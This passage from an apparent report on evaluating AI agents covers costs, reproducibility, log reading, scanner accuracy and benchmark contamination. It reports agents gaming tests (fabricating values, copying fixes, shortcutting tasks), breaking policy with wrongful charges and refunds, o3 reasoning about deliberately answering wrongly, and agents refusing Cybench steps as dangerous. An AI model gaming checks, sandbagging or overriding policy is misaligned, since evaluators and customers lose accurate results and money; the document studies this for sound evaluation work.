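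Costs can also change how we interpret a business test. In September, GPT-6 Astra finished a Vending-Bench year with $1,087 more than GPT-6 Sol, but its model fees were $706 higher, so its lead after fees was only $381. The benchmark does not charge agents for these fees, which is reasonable for a test of ability but would be odd in an account of profit.

Evaluators should therefore choose several budgets in advance, such as $1, $10 and $100 per task, and report the success rate and its interval at each. The totals should include failed runs and retries. Kapoor and colleagues suggest measuring success per dollar for open-world evaluations too, where a team can afford enough runs. Making only the $100 runs and counting from the logs how many had succeeded by the time they had spent $1 would save money, but it can underestimate what an agent would do with a small budget, because an agent that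 knows it has $100 may spend the first dollar exploring.

Prices change, so a report that gives costs in dollars should also give the number of tokens and the date of the price list. It should separate new input from cached input, which is text that the provider has recently processed and charges less for. In one comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the same job on the same hosted model cost $0.08 with the scaffold pi and $1.86 with Claude Code, mostly because the provider served far more of pi's input from its cache.

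### What changes between one run and the next

Even an evaluator with unlimited money may be unable to repeat a run. Dong and colleagues audited failed runs, including 23 from AssistantBench, which sends agents to the open web. Five of the 23 had failed because the task no longer worked. In one, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next. The audit found no broken tasks in 46 failed runs from WebArena and VisualWebArena, which use their own copies of websites. By the rule of three, broken tasks could still cause up to about 6% of such failures, but that is well below the five in 23 from AssistantBench.

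The model can change too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice and keep the same name. Services that pass requests on to several providers may also deliver versions of a model that store the weights with different precision. A company that tests an agent in March and again in June may credit its new prompts with a change in results that came partly from a different model. It can prevent this by downloading an open model and running it on its own machines, but it can't do this with the leading closed models, which their developers can also withdraw.

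Changes in tools and scaffolds are easier to notice when they stop a run. An OpenAI update removed one setting from o3 and o4-mini and broke several scaffolds at once. Changes that don't stop a run can also have a large effect. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment by Lewis in which changing only how the scaffold handled the model's limited memory raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Anyone who repeats an evaluation with "the same agent" therefore needs the exact version of the scaffold as well as the model's name.

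Finally, a result can become outdated as conditions change. The programs in the flight task were tuned and scored on flights from 2006. On flights from 2007, they kept only a third of their improvement over the starting program. The original measurement was correct and repeatable, but it overstated how well the programs would do a year later.

### Rerunning an agent and rechecking its result

Researchers can repeat an evaluation by running the agent again, which tests whether it would succeed again, or by using the saved logs to recheck the grading and statistics. Rechecking costs much less and is still possible when the website or model is no longer available. The audit by Dong and colleagues used no new runs, and Nguyen and Fithian needed only METR's published results.

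Saved logs don't show what the agent would have done with more money or a different supplier, and checking one log five times still gives evidence about only one run. Logs may also lack important information, and Dong and colleagues could not decide 5 of their 150 cases from the recorded evidence. Their audit is hard to repeat exactly because one of their two model judges was a version of Claude Sonnet and their files don't record which version. People reviewed 104 of the verdicts, but the other 46 rest on the agreement of the two models.

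Evaluators can make a rerun closer to the original in several ways. A container packages a program with exact versions of the other software it needs, so that it behaves the same way on different machines. A frozen website is a private copy that does not change. A fixed random seed makes a simulation repeat the same chance events. A versioned grader is scoring code or criteria with a version number that a report can cite.

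| Method | What it holds steady | What can still vary | Realism it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Operating system, files and installed tools | Hosted models, live websites | Software updates, unusual hardware, other people's changes |
| Frozen website | Pages, prices and search results | The agent's choices | New information, other users, CAPTCHAs and outages |
| Fixed seed | Random events in the simulation | The model's wording and decisions | The range of luck that a real business meets |
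| Versioned grader | Rules for scoring | The work being scored, and any hosted model used as a judge | Changing standards, and objections nobody foresaw |

A container can make a task unrealistic. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to show the battery percentage, which was impossible on a virtual machine that reported no battery. Every rerun would have failed the same way. A frozen copy of a shopping site gives every agent the same products, but it can't show whether an agent copes with an item that sells out between the search and the purchase. One sensible compromise is to compare agents on the frozen copy and then try the best few on the live site.

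Seeds are most useful in sets. If every agent faces the same five simulated years, a cold summer hurts all of them alike, and the difference between two averages over n runs has a variance of

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

where ρ is the correlation between two agents' results on the same seed. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed. In a long simulation the benefit may be smaller, because two agents that order different drinks soon face different situations even in the same weather. Using only one seed would be a mistake, since an agent could win because that particular year suited its stock.

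Versioning a grader lets evaluators correct it and still compare new results with older ones. If the saved logs of earlier agents contain the finished work, evaluators can apply the new grader to them and publish both scores. When a grader uses a hosted language model, a version number on the prompt is not enough, because the provider may replace the model. Evaluators can keep a small set of runs that people have already graded and have the grader score them again before each new comparison. If its scores on those runs have changed, part of any new difference between agents may come from the grader.

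## What do logs show that scores hide?

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* shows how much a score leaves out with the example of a web benchmark that gives 0 both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details during the task. A passing score can hide just as much, because an agent that works out a repair gets the same mark as one that copies it from the project's history. Evaluators have to read the logs to tell such agents apart.

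### What a usable log contains

In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent starts with, such as the task, the rules, the tools and the scaffold's settings. The execution is the loop in which the model reasons and calls tools and the environment replies, sometimes with an error message. The outputs are the finished work, the reason the run stopped, and the grading, including the grader's instructions and input. If one part is missing, some questions have no answer:

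| Missing part | What evaluators can no longer tell | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether the agent broke a rule or had conflicting instructions | AssistantBench told agents to return a blank if they found no answer, but the scaffold told them to return text and mark it as unsuccessful |
| Execution | How the agent got its result, and whether the agent or a tool failed | Agents on SWE-bench looked up the future repair in the project's history |
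| Outputs | Whether the agent or the grader made the mistake | In one τ-bench task, a type error made the grader reject correct actions |

Collecting an agent's inputs takes some work, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's developer may each add instructions. Subagents create further gaps in the logs. In the TabPFN run they analysed, Pilditch and colleagues traced 922 times when one agent session opened a file written by another, but could not assign a purpose to 558 of them. They suggest that harnesses also record what each read returned and which version of the file was read.

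Logs also come in different formats, so a tool built for one may not work on another. Kirgis and colleagues call for formats that work across tools.

### Three groups of threats

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of public logs, compared their findings with reports from organizations such as METR and AISI, and sorted the problems into three groups.

In the first group, the score does not match the agent's ability. Scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that each hide a secret string, were too high when agents found the exact strings in solutions that people had posted online. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the accepted ranges for numerical answers were too narrow, which understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.

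An accurate score can also be a poor guide to actual use. On web navigation tests, for example, pop-ups and CAPTCHAs kept stopping agents that had improved in other ways. A company whose website has such obstacles would see little of that improvement.

The last group is about harm. In one analysis, web agents managed code repositories and online shops under a written policy, and they violated that policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. The agents might well do the work equally well in a real shop, but the shop's owner would not want it done that way.

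### From reading logs to measuring something

Kirgis and colleagues give four principles for log analysis. Evaluators should first choose which kind of threat they are investigating, because this determines how much proof they need. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases. People can easily check each suspected case, so the search should mainly avoid missing any. Showing that a habit correlates with success is harder, because missed cases and false alarms both distort the comparison.

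Evaluators should then check that the logs contain what they need to answer their question. They need the full instructions to analyze cheating, and the result of every run to compare successes with failures.

The third principle is to validate the labels. Evaluators start with a general question, read some logs, and narrow the question down to a *rubric*, a written procedure for deciding whether a log shows a certain behaviour. People then label logs that weren't used to write the rubric, and evaluators compare these labels with the automatic ones to measure how often the automatic labels are right.

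Finally, evaluators should compare how often each label appears in failed and successful runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that on SciCode, which asks agents to program scientific algorithms, at least one tool call went wrong in 97.7% of failed runs and in every successful run. The presence of a tool-call error therefore doesn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

On AssistantBench, the analysis found a technical barrier, such as a crashed browser, in 56.4% of failed runs and only 2.3% of successful ones. Much of this difference follows from the rubric's definition, which counted a barrier only if the run ended without a final answer, and such a run can hardly succeed.

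Kirgis and colleagues also warn against making causal claims without an experiment. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* analysis, agents that checked their own work succeeded more often on all three benchmarks, and their odds of success were still 87% higher after adjusting for differences between models, benchmarks and tasks. That paper presents this as a causal result, but checking may be a sign of success rather than a cause, because an agent already close to a solution has more to check. To test this, researchers would have to save a run partway through, add or remove the check, and let the agent continue. The project could not afford such experiments.

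### How log reading doubled a τ-bench score

To demonstrate the principles, Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. All the models used the same simple scaffold. The researchers measured pass^5, the chance that all five runs of a task succeed.

They first looked for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all agents, and for tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. A better agent should do better on a sound task, so the opposite pattern suggests the task is flawed.

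The logs of these tasks helped the researchers write a rubric for failed runs. The grader first checks whether the agent followed the airline's policy and did what the customer wanted. If it did both, the grader checks whether a fault in the task or the answer key explains the failure. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric to the full logs and had to cite evidence for each verdict. The researchers then checked every task themselves.

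Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous; one set did not specify which reservation to cancel. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. One tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

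When Kirgis and colleagues left out these 25 tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original figure was thus 48% too low, which is the "nearly 50%" in the paper's summary. The two averages also show how agents did on the faulty tasks:

2 × 20.8% − 40.0% = 1.6%

Dropping tasks that agents almost never pass raises the average whether those tasks are faulty or just hard, so the correction depends on the judgement that they are faulty. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, including 20 of the 25. Dropping only the 20 tasks that both teams flagged would raise pass^5 to 33–35%, so most of the increase doesn't depend on the disputed tasks.

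The corrected figure could also be too high. The rubric covers only failed runs, so it misses unearned passes, such as those an agent gets on this benchmark by doing nothing.

In a second analysis, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents with the same score would be equally safe to use. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. They used a language model to search the logs of these tasks for cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline using GPT-4 Turbo would lose money quickly if its customers learned this. The ratio is imprecise because it comes from only 13 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues report the accuracy of the language model's labels only for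 the first analysis.

### What 21,730 runs contained

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* applied log reading on a much larger scale. Its team made 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks for about $40,000, and released all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens. Reading that much text at 250 words a minute would take one person about 60 years of full-time work, although some of it is probably repeated, because scaffolds often resend the same history at each step.

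The team had a language model read 2,184 of the logs, from four benchmarks. On AssistantBench, it found eight cases in which an agent had come across the correct answer in a copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. The paper's summary describes agents searching for the benchmark instead of solving the task, but in the published extracts the agents found test material without looking for it. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched for files on the dog genome, landed on a page of the benchmark on Hugging Face, and went on looking for the real source. In another, it was looking for the closest place to eat at 11 p.m. near a state park. It found the question in a dataset with the answer "McDonald's", noted that the dataset seemed to be for testing AI systems, and planned to check the restaurant's opening hours.

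Agents took clearer shortcuts on CORE-Bench, which asks them to run a paper's code and report the results. When the code would not run, one agent guessed which of two methods used more energy, based on what such methods usually do. Another entered made-up values into the program. The grader can't distinguish a correct guess from a reproduced result.

The harmful actions come from τ-bench. Claude Opus 4.1 charged a customer $2,010 to the wrong payment method, although the customer's budget was $1,000. In another run, it paid with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the payment. GPT-5 also used a wrong payment method, and Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 instead of $100. A wrong charge normally fails the database comparison, so the score counts it as a failure. Readers can see from the log that this failure cost the customer money, which a polite refusal to help would not have done.

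The paper lists eight of these errors but gives no rate, so they don't support its statement that agents "often" take such actions. All eight also come from a scaffold whose scores the team threw out. After spending $1,000 on the runs, the team found from the logs that the scaffold, which is part of τ-bench's official code, had example conversations that included tasks from the test itself. The leak doesn't explain the wrong payments, since seeing test tasks in advance should have made agents better. But flawed tasks could still explain some of them, because Kirgis and colleagues later found that one task does not specify the payment method.

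### How people read logs that are too long to read

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people first read a sample of logs themselves. The sample should include passes and failures, short and long runs, and runs that nearly reached a limit. Successes after very few steps deserve particular attention because the agent may have found a shortcut. Reading the five turns before and after a suspicious moment can be more useful than reading the whole log.

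Their own example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench. They read some of the failed runs and found that the agent had refused key steps as too dangerous or had stopped halfway. They then searched all the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but found only a few cases, because models refuse in many different ways and some clear refusals contained none of the words. A better search needs a reader that understands the text, in practice another language model.

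Dubois and colleagues use Inspect Scout, an open-source library for building *scanners*, which automatically check logs for a pattern. A scanner can be a keyword search or a set of instructions for a language model. With Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, the user writes a rubric in ordinary language and a model applies it to thousands of logs. The user can then refine the rubric after seeing what it flags. Both the τ-bench study and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used Docent.

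Transect is an open-source package by Pilditch and colleagues for following a single long run. It puts the agent's activities, token use, subagents and messages from people on one timeline, and links every label to the part of the log it describes. In the TabPFN run, the main agent produced 580 outputs and launched 79 subagents. Reviewing and writing the paper used 10.7 million of the 14.5 million tokens used for new work, while thinking of solutions used about 22,000.

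In the same analysis, 18 of the 46 references in the agent's finished paper could not be confirmed in any of three databases, compared with 4 of 69 in the human researchers' paper on the same question. This doesn't prove that the agent invented the 18, but a reviewer would have to check each one.

The subagent counts are firmer than the figures for thinking of solutions, because software can count subagents directly, while the other figures depend on a language model's labels. A separate set of labels put only two of the 580 outputs under forming hypotheses, but each output gets a single label, so an idea that came up while the agent was fixing a program would not count. Pilditch and colleagues had the model label every output five times, and all five labels agreed in 82% of cases. They stress that this shows consistency, not correctness, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

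### How often do model-based readers get it wrong?

In the τ-bench study, Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 tasks to be faulty. GPT-5 flagged 23 of them, along with 12 sound tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24, along with nine sound tasks. If the researchers had trusted either model without checking, they would have thrown out many good tasks. The models may also be less accurate than they appear here, because the researchers had the models' flags when they made their own list.

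*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that people agreed with 87% to 100% of the model's flags that they checked, depending on the benchmark. They checked only flagged runs, so these figures don't show how much the model missed.

The most detailed test comes from Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built scanners for four kinds of flaw, ran them with two models on logs from benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench, and had people grade a sample of the logs. In each cell, the first figure is the share of flawed logs that the scanner found, and the second is the share of sound logs that it wrongly flagged.

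| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can get at the answer | 70%, 16% | 42%, 5% | 75%, 20% |
| The required form of the answer is unclear | 25%, 3% | 45%, 11% | 61%, 13% |
| The agent can pass by guessing | 93%, 14% | 44%, 6% | 93%, 17% |
| A tool or the environment fails | 74%, 11% | 17%, 8% | 78%, 17% |

These estimates are rough because confirmed flaws were rare. The 74% estimate for tool failures, for example, has a 95% interval from 42% to 100%. The human grades are also imperfect, since the graders could see the scanners' output and may have missed flaws. Both scanner models were mid-range, and Mohl and colleagues did not try to maximize their performance, so stronger models may do better.

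A false alarm rate of 16% sounds tolerable, but sound logs usually far outnumber flawed ones. If a share v of logs has a flaw, and a scanner finds a share s of these and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of flags that are real = sv / (sv + f(1 − v))

Suppose the agent had access to the answer in 50 of 1,000 logged runs. GPT-5.4 would flag 35 of those 50 logs but also 152 of the other 950, so fewer than one in five flags would be correct. Averaging the two models' grades, which Mohl and colleagues also tried, would reduce the false alarms to 38 but find only about 20 of the 50.

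Many false alarms came from missing context. The scanners flagged almost every CVE-Bench log for access to hidden information, but the agents' task in CVE-Bench is to get that information. They also reported missing software on CORE-Bench, where installing the software is part of the task.

Checking one finished answer is easier for a model than scanning a long log, where it has to find a relevant event and know whether it was allowed. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analysis, uses a model to decide whether each answer is correct. When people judged 450 of these answers without seeing the model's verdicts, they disagreed with it on only 31.

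Scanners therefore work well for finding suspicious logs for people to check. Their results are much weaker evidence that a problem is absent. If people find no real flaw among n scanned logs, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the flaw rate of about 3/n for flaws the scanner can detect, and about 3/(sn) for all flaws, where s is the share of flaws the scanner detects. With s = 0.5, ruling out a flaw rate of 5% takes about 120 logs, which is also the number Mohl and colleagues recommend. With s = 0.17, the share of tool failures that Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected, it takes about 350.

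### Does written reasoning show why an agent acted?

Logs often include the model's written reasoning, which can show whether it considered doing badly on purpose. In tests by Apollo Research, which Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a very good result in physics would count against it and that it should deliberately give wrong answers. In another case, it considered doing badly but then answered honestly, so its score was the same as if the idea had never come up.

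A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its action, and log-reading tools can't settle whether it was. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner that checks whether a model's reasoning agrees with its final answer. The scanner's instructions sensibly rule out claims about what happens inside the model, because a model could reach an answer for one reason and write down a different one that fits it equally well.

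Much of what logs show does not depend on the model's written reasoning. If an agent opens a project's history, the log records that tool call whatever the model wrote about it. In one CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a program by using its secret key. The key was not in the instructions or in any tool's output, so the model had almost certainly memorized it from public code. Evaluators can infer this just by comparing the run's inputs with the agent's actions. Both scanners and the human grader rated it only a possible violation, because a real attacker could also know the key.

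Evaluators can treat a written plan to cheat as a good reason to investigate, but they should not take the absence of one as evidence of honesty.

### Would better graders make log reading unnecessary?

Many of the problems in this section are faults in benchmarks, and designers can fix some of them by building better ones. CORE-Bench rejected "light blue" when its answer key had "blue", and a more flexible grader would fix that for every future run. Once τ-bench's designers have corrected an answer key, nobody needs to read logs to find that error again.

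Kirgis and colleagues reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut, and a task in CORE-Bench supports them. It asks for the labels of two lines in a graph, which the agent is supposed to produce by running three programs. GPT-5.4 read the labels in the code that draws the graph and never ran the programs. Its answer was correct, so a grader that checks only answers couldn't have detected the shortcut. Designers could change the question now that they know about the shortcut, but Mohl and colleagues believe that nobody had reported this weakness before their scanners found it.

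The shortcut would be a success for a user who only wanted to know the labels, since reading them in the code is the quickest way to find out. But CORE-Bench uses the labels to test whether an agent can reproduce research, and this run doesn't show whether it can.

Better graders are still necessary, because some faults don't appear in the log. Mohl and colleagues point out that their scanners can't detect an error in the scoring code if the log doesn't show it. An evaluator who reads every log but never tests the grader could still publish a wrong score.

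Reading logs also costs money that could pay for more runs, though one careful reading costs much less than another run. In a run of 100 steps where each step adds 1,000 tokens and the scaffold resends the full history every time, the agent's model processes about 5 million tokens, while the finished log has only 100,000. Having a similarly priced model read the log once would cost about 2% as much as the run, or about 17% if the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has recently processed. With that discount on the run, reading every log five times, as Pilditch and colleagues did to test their labels, can cost nearly as much as a second run unless the provider discounts the repeated readings too.

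## Does publishing prompts, responses and scoring code make a test more valid or less?

Because the logs were public, Dong and colleagues could audit 150 failed runs without paying for new ones. But a public log of a successful run also shows later agents how to solve the task. Publication doesn't change scores already earned, and it helps outsiders check them, but it can make the test less valid for every model trained afterwards.

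### What each item gives away

An evaluator can publish some parts of a test and keep others private. The parts differ in how much their release helps outsiders find errors and how much harm it can do.

| Published item | Errors outsiders can find | How release can spoil later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompts | Vague, contradictory or unrealistic instructions | Developers can train on the tasks or on close variations |
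| Environment code | Broken tools, impossible tasks, answers left within reach | Developers can build practice environments that closely resemble the test |
| Scoring code | Tests that are too strict or too lenient, graders an agent can tamper with | Training can aim at whatever earns points |
| Reference answers | Wrong or incomplete answers | Models can memorize them, and agents can look them up |
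| Responses and logs | Unearned passes, wrongful failures, harmful actions | Successful runs contain solutions, and often the questions too |
| Run settings | Unequal budgets, missing tools, different model versions | Hardly at all |

Outsiders often need to compare two of these items to find a fault. In the SWE-bench task that required a function called `get_annotation`, for example, the fault is visible only when someone reads the description alongside the tests. An evaluator who publishes prompts but no tests therefore lets developers train models on the tasks without letting outsiders check whether the tasks are fair.

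Publishing reference answers harms validity the most, because it can let an agent look up the answer to a hard problem instead of solving it. In programming tests, publishing the scoring code reveals almost as much, since code that checks for a certain output has to contain that output. An agent that knew the demand formula in Vending-Bench could calculate good prices instead of learning them from sales, even though a simulated business has no single correct answer to leak.

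Logs can reveal test questions that the evaluator never meant to store. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports an example from a study of small models answering questions from a gated benchmark, which people can download only after accepting its terms. The team saved a hash of each prompt, a short code calculated from the text, instead of the prompt itself. But the models had repeated the questions in their reasoning, and when the team searched the logs for word sequences from the questions before release, it found 5,669 matches in 198 files. The team published the derived data openly and put the raw logs behind the same terms as the benchmark. Searching for word sequences finds only exact wording, so a log that passes may still contain a paraphrase or a worked solution.

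### How answers reach a model

Contamination doesn't always require anyone to publish the test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds:

1. *Direct* contamination means that the training data contain the task itself, in its original words or rephrased. In an earlier experiment that they cite, training a fairly small model on rephrased test questions raised its score to the level of GPT-4.
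2. *Derivative* contamination means that the training data contain the source of the task, such as the published case report behind a private medical question.
3. *Temporal* contamination means that the model already knows an outcome it is supposed to predict, because its training data extend past the event.
4. *Distributional* contamination means that the task is new but follows a pattern so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
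5. *Acquired* contamination means that the agent gets the answer during the run, from files in the environment, from the web, or by breaking out of the environment.

Keeping a test set private prevents direct contamination and also stops an agent from finding the test on the web. Angulo and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they argue that it prevents only direct contamination. But an agent can still find the case report, and a developer can train on similar tasks without having seen the test.

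Acquired contamination depends on the run as well as the benchmark. A task that is clean when an agent has no internet access can become contaminated when the agent is given access. The benchmark's designers therefore can't rule out contamination for everyone who uses their tasks, so whoever runs the test has to control access and check the logs.

Publishing scoring code causes a different problem, because it shows what earns points. Even if the answers stay secret, a developer can use the code to score practice attempts in training. A model trained with KernelBench's original grader, for example, could learn to write kernels that work for only one input shape, without ever practising on the benchmark's own tasks.

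Dong and colleagues warn that a company can also contaminate its own private tests by reusing evaluation logs as training data or by leaving answers in internal documents that its agents can search.

### How much do agents gain by finding answers online?

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues measured how often search agents find a benchmark's answers during a test. They tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA.

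The agents did better on the contaminated questions of Humanity's Last Exam than on the others, but those questions might just have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15 percentage points. Spread over the whole exam, that is a gain of only about half a point:

3.4% × 15 points ≈ 0.5 points

Han and colleagues point out that small differences can decide rankings, and that o3 beat o4-mini on this exam by only 2.2 points. Half a point is too little to explain that lead, but it could reverse the order of two models with closer scores.

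The half point covers one website, and the check only searched web addresses for the benchmark's name. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the agents could use only pages from before the benchmark's release. Part of that drop may come from losing useful newer pages, not just leaked answers. The effect also depends on the search tool, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

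Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built BenchJack, searched for leaks across the whole web in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions, and a language model judged whether each page the agent visited gave away the answer. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

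| Question set | Score without search | Score with search | Questions where the agent found the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

The last column also shows the most points the detected leaks can have added, because a leaked answer can make at most one question correct. On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12 points, and the leaks account for less than one point of that. On MedQA and the MMLU subjects, they could account for the whole rise. The true limits are probably somewhat higher, because the detector had found only 83% of the leaks when people checked it on Medbullets.

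Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions where no search result pointed to benchmark material. But the agent found the benchmark's answer to only three of the 149 questions, which explains at most two points of the gap. The other two points may be due to chance, or to the excluded questions being easier.

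A leak also has little effect on a score if the model can answer the question without it. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Counting leaks shows how exposed a test is, but to measure how much they inflate a score, evaluators have to block the leaked pages and rerun the same questions, as Han and colleagues did.

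These experiments used short questions. An agent can seldom copy the answer to a long task in one step, but it can use a published log as step-by-step instructions. Kapoor and colleagues expect future agents to come across descriptions of the CRUX evaluations while doing unrelated work.

### The case for publishing

Outsiders have found many of the faults in well-known benchmarks because the material was public. In τ-bench, for example, two teams independently flagged 20 of the same tasks after comparing the airline's policy with the answer key. Outsiders can't check a private test this way, and there is no reason to expect its designers to make fewer mistakes. Their mistakes affect the scores until someone with access notices.

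Few published results get an independent check. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 of them and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organizations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. Without the prompts, settings and scoring code, a reader can't tell which result to believe.

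Publication can even help prevent contamination. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that honest developers can filter test material out of their training data more easily if they know what it is. Models' published responses to each question also let outsiders look for suspicious patterns, such as a model doing much better on old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. The paper treats these patterns as grounds for investigation, not as proof.

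Secret tests can also favor whoever has access. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. OpenAI had announced a record score on the benchmark the month before, and outsiders had no way to confirm that it had not trained on the problems.

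### The case for secrecy

Publication is hard to reverse. Designers can correct a fault in a private test at any time, but they can't remove a published test from models that have already trained on it. They also can't control how it is copied. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were gated on Hugging Face, but users had downloaded them and uploaded open versions. Han and colleagues asked for some of these copies to be removed or gated, but that can't undo earlier downloads.

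Anyone who relies on a published test has to trust every developer to keep it out of training, and outsiders can't check this because the leading developers don't release their training data. With a secret test, they have to trust one evaluator to have built and run it properly, but a few independent experts can check that work if they get access to the tasks and logs. This is a strong argument for keeping most of a test private if evaluators want to use it on many future models.

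The argument against publishing is much weaker for a single run that nobody plans to repeat in the same form. When Kapoor and colleagues published the log of CRUX #1, little was left to protect because the app was already in the App Store. Publishing the TabPFN log, however, would have revealed a question from an unpublished paper.

### Private tasks beside a public sample

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) try to get some of the benefits of both approaches by publishing only some of their tasks. The benchmark contains long computer tasks from 55 fields, such as laying out a circuit board, and most are based on projects that professionals had already completed. Of 1,490 tasks, 150 are public, 1,017 are private, and 323 are awaiting a final quality check. Anyone can use the public tasks to see what the test is like and try an agent on it, while the private ones remain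 available for cleaner comparisons.

The team also rotates the tasks. Private tasks move into the public set from time to time, and older public tasks retire. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives the interval as about six months and the size of the current public set as 122. If every release used up 122 private tasks and nobody added new ones, the private pool would last for

1,017 / 122 ≈ 8.3 releases

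or about four years. The designers plan to keep adding tasks, but each one needs an expert's past project, software engineering and several reviews. Rotation also makes it harder to measure progress, because a higher score may come from an easier set of tasks unless evaluators rerun older models on the new set.

A public sample that resembles the private pool can help detect contamination. Sun and colleagues report that theirs does, so a model that scores much higher on the public tasks has probably benefited from seeing them or practising on similar ones. With 122 public and 1,017 private tasks and scores near 45%, the standard error of the difference is

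√(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/122 + 1/1,017)) ≈ 4.8 points

A gap therefore has to reach about 9 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. A smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed.

Readers also need to know which tasks a score comes from. Snorkel AI says private tasks determine the official leaderboard, but the table on its page appears to report results on the 122 public tasks, because every pass rate matches a whole number of them. Gemini 4 Carbon leads that table with 45.9%, or 56 tasks, ahead of Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53 each. A lead of three public tasks is weak evidence that one model is better, even without contamination.

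Private tasks also leak when they are used. To test a hosted model, an evaluator has to send the tasks to the developer's servers. On a long task, the developer receives nearly everything the agent reads and writes. A contract can forbid the developer to keep this text or train on it, but the evaluator usually can't verify that the developer complies.

### Other ways to limit the damage

Evaluators can use tasks that are newer than the model, such as forecasts of future events or questions from unpublished papers. These can't be in the training data if the developer reports the cutoff date correctly. But new tasks can follow old patterns, and their answers may appear online before the test is over. Angulo and colleagues suggest checking for familiar patterns by changing names and numbers or adding irrelevant details, and reporting scores for both the original and altered versions. Tasks also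 stay new for only one generation of models, so somebody has to keep producing new ones.

Delayed release keeps a test private while it is in use, so outsiders' checks may come too late to matter. SWE-bench Pro stopped being useful for comparing the best models within eight months, so a one-year delay would have hidden its broken tasks for that whole time. Encrypting a test stops software from collecting it by accident, but only until somebody uploads a readable copy. Han and colleagues also warn that capable agents may learn to get past simple encryption.

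An evaluator who delays release can at least prove that the tasks stayed the same. *ClawProBench* (2026), which tests agents on workplace tasks, records hashes of its 68 private scenarios. If the designers changed a scenario after seeing the results, its hash would no longer match. A matching hash shows that a scenario hasn't changed, but the scenario could still be badly written.

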